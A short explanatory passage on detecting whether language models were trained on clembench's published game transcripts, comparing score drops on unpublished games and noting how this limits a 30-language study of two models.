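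Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has been trained on the games, since a company could train on clembench's public transcripts without intending to. The best check is to have the model play unpublished games and compare its drop in score with that of models known to be untrained. Untrained models also score lower on the unseen games, by 28% for the 27B model and 22% for the 9B model, but the trained 9B model scores 59% lower. Another warning sign is a high "percentage played" score with a poor IFEval score, a combination that training by imitation produced in both Playpen and Li's study. The 30-language study of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 used clembench's published games, so it can't rule out that training on them contributed to the models' scores.
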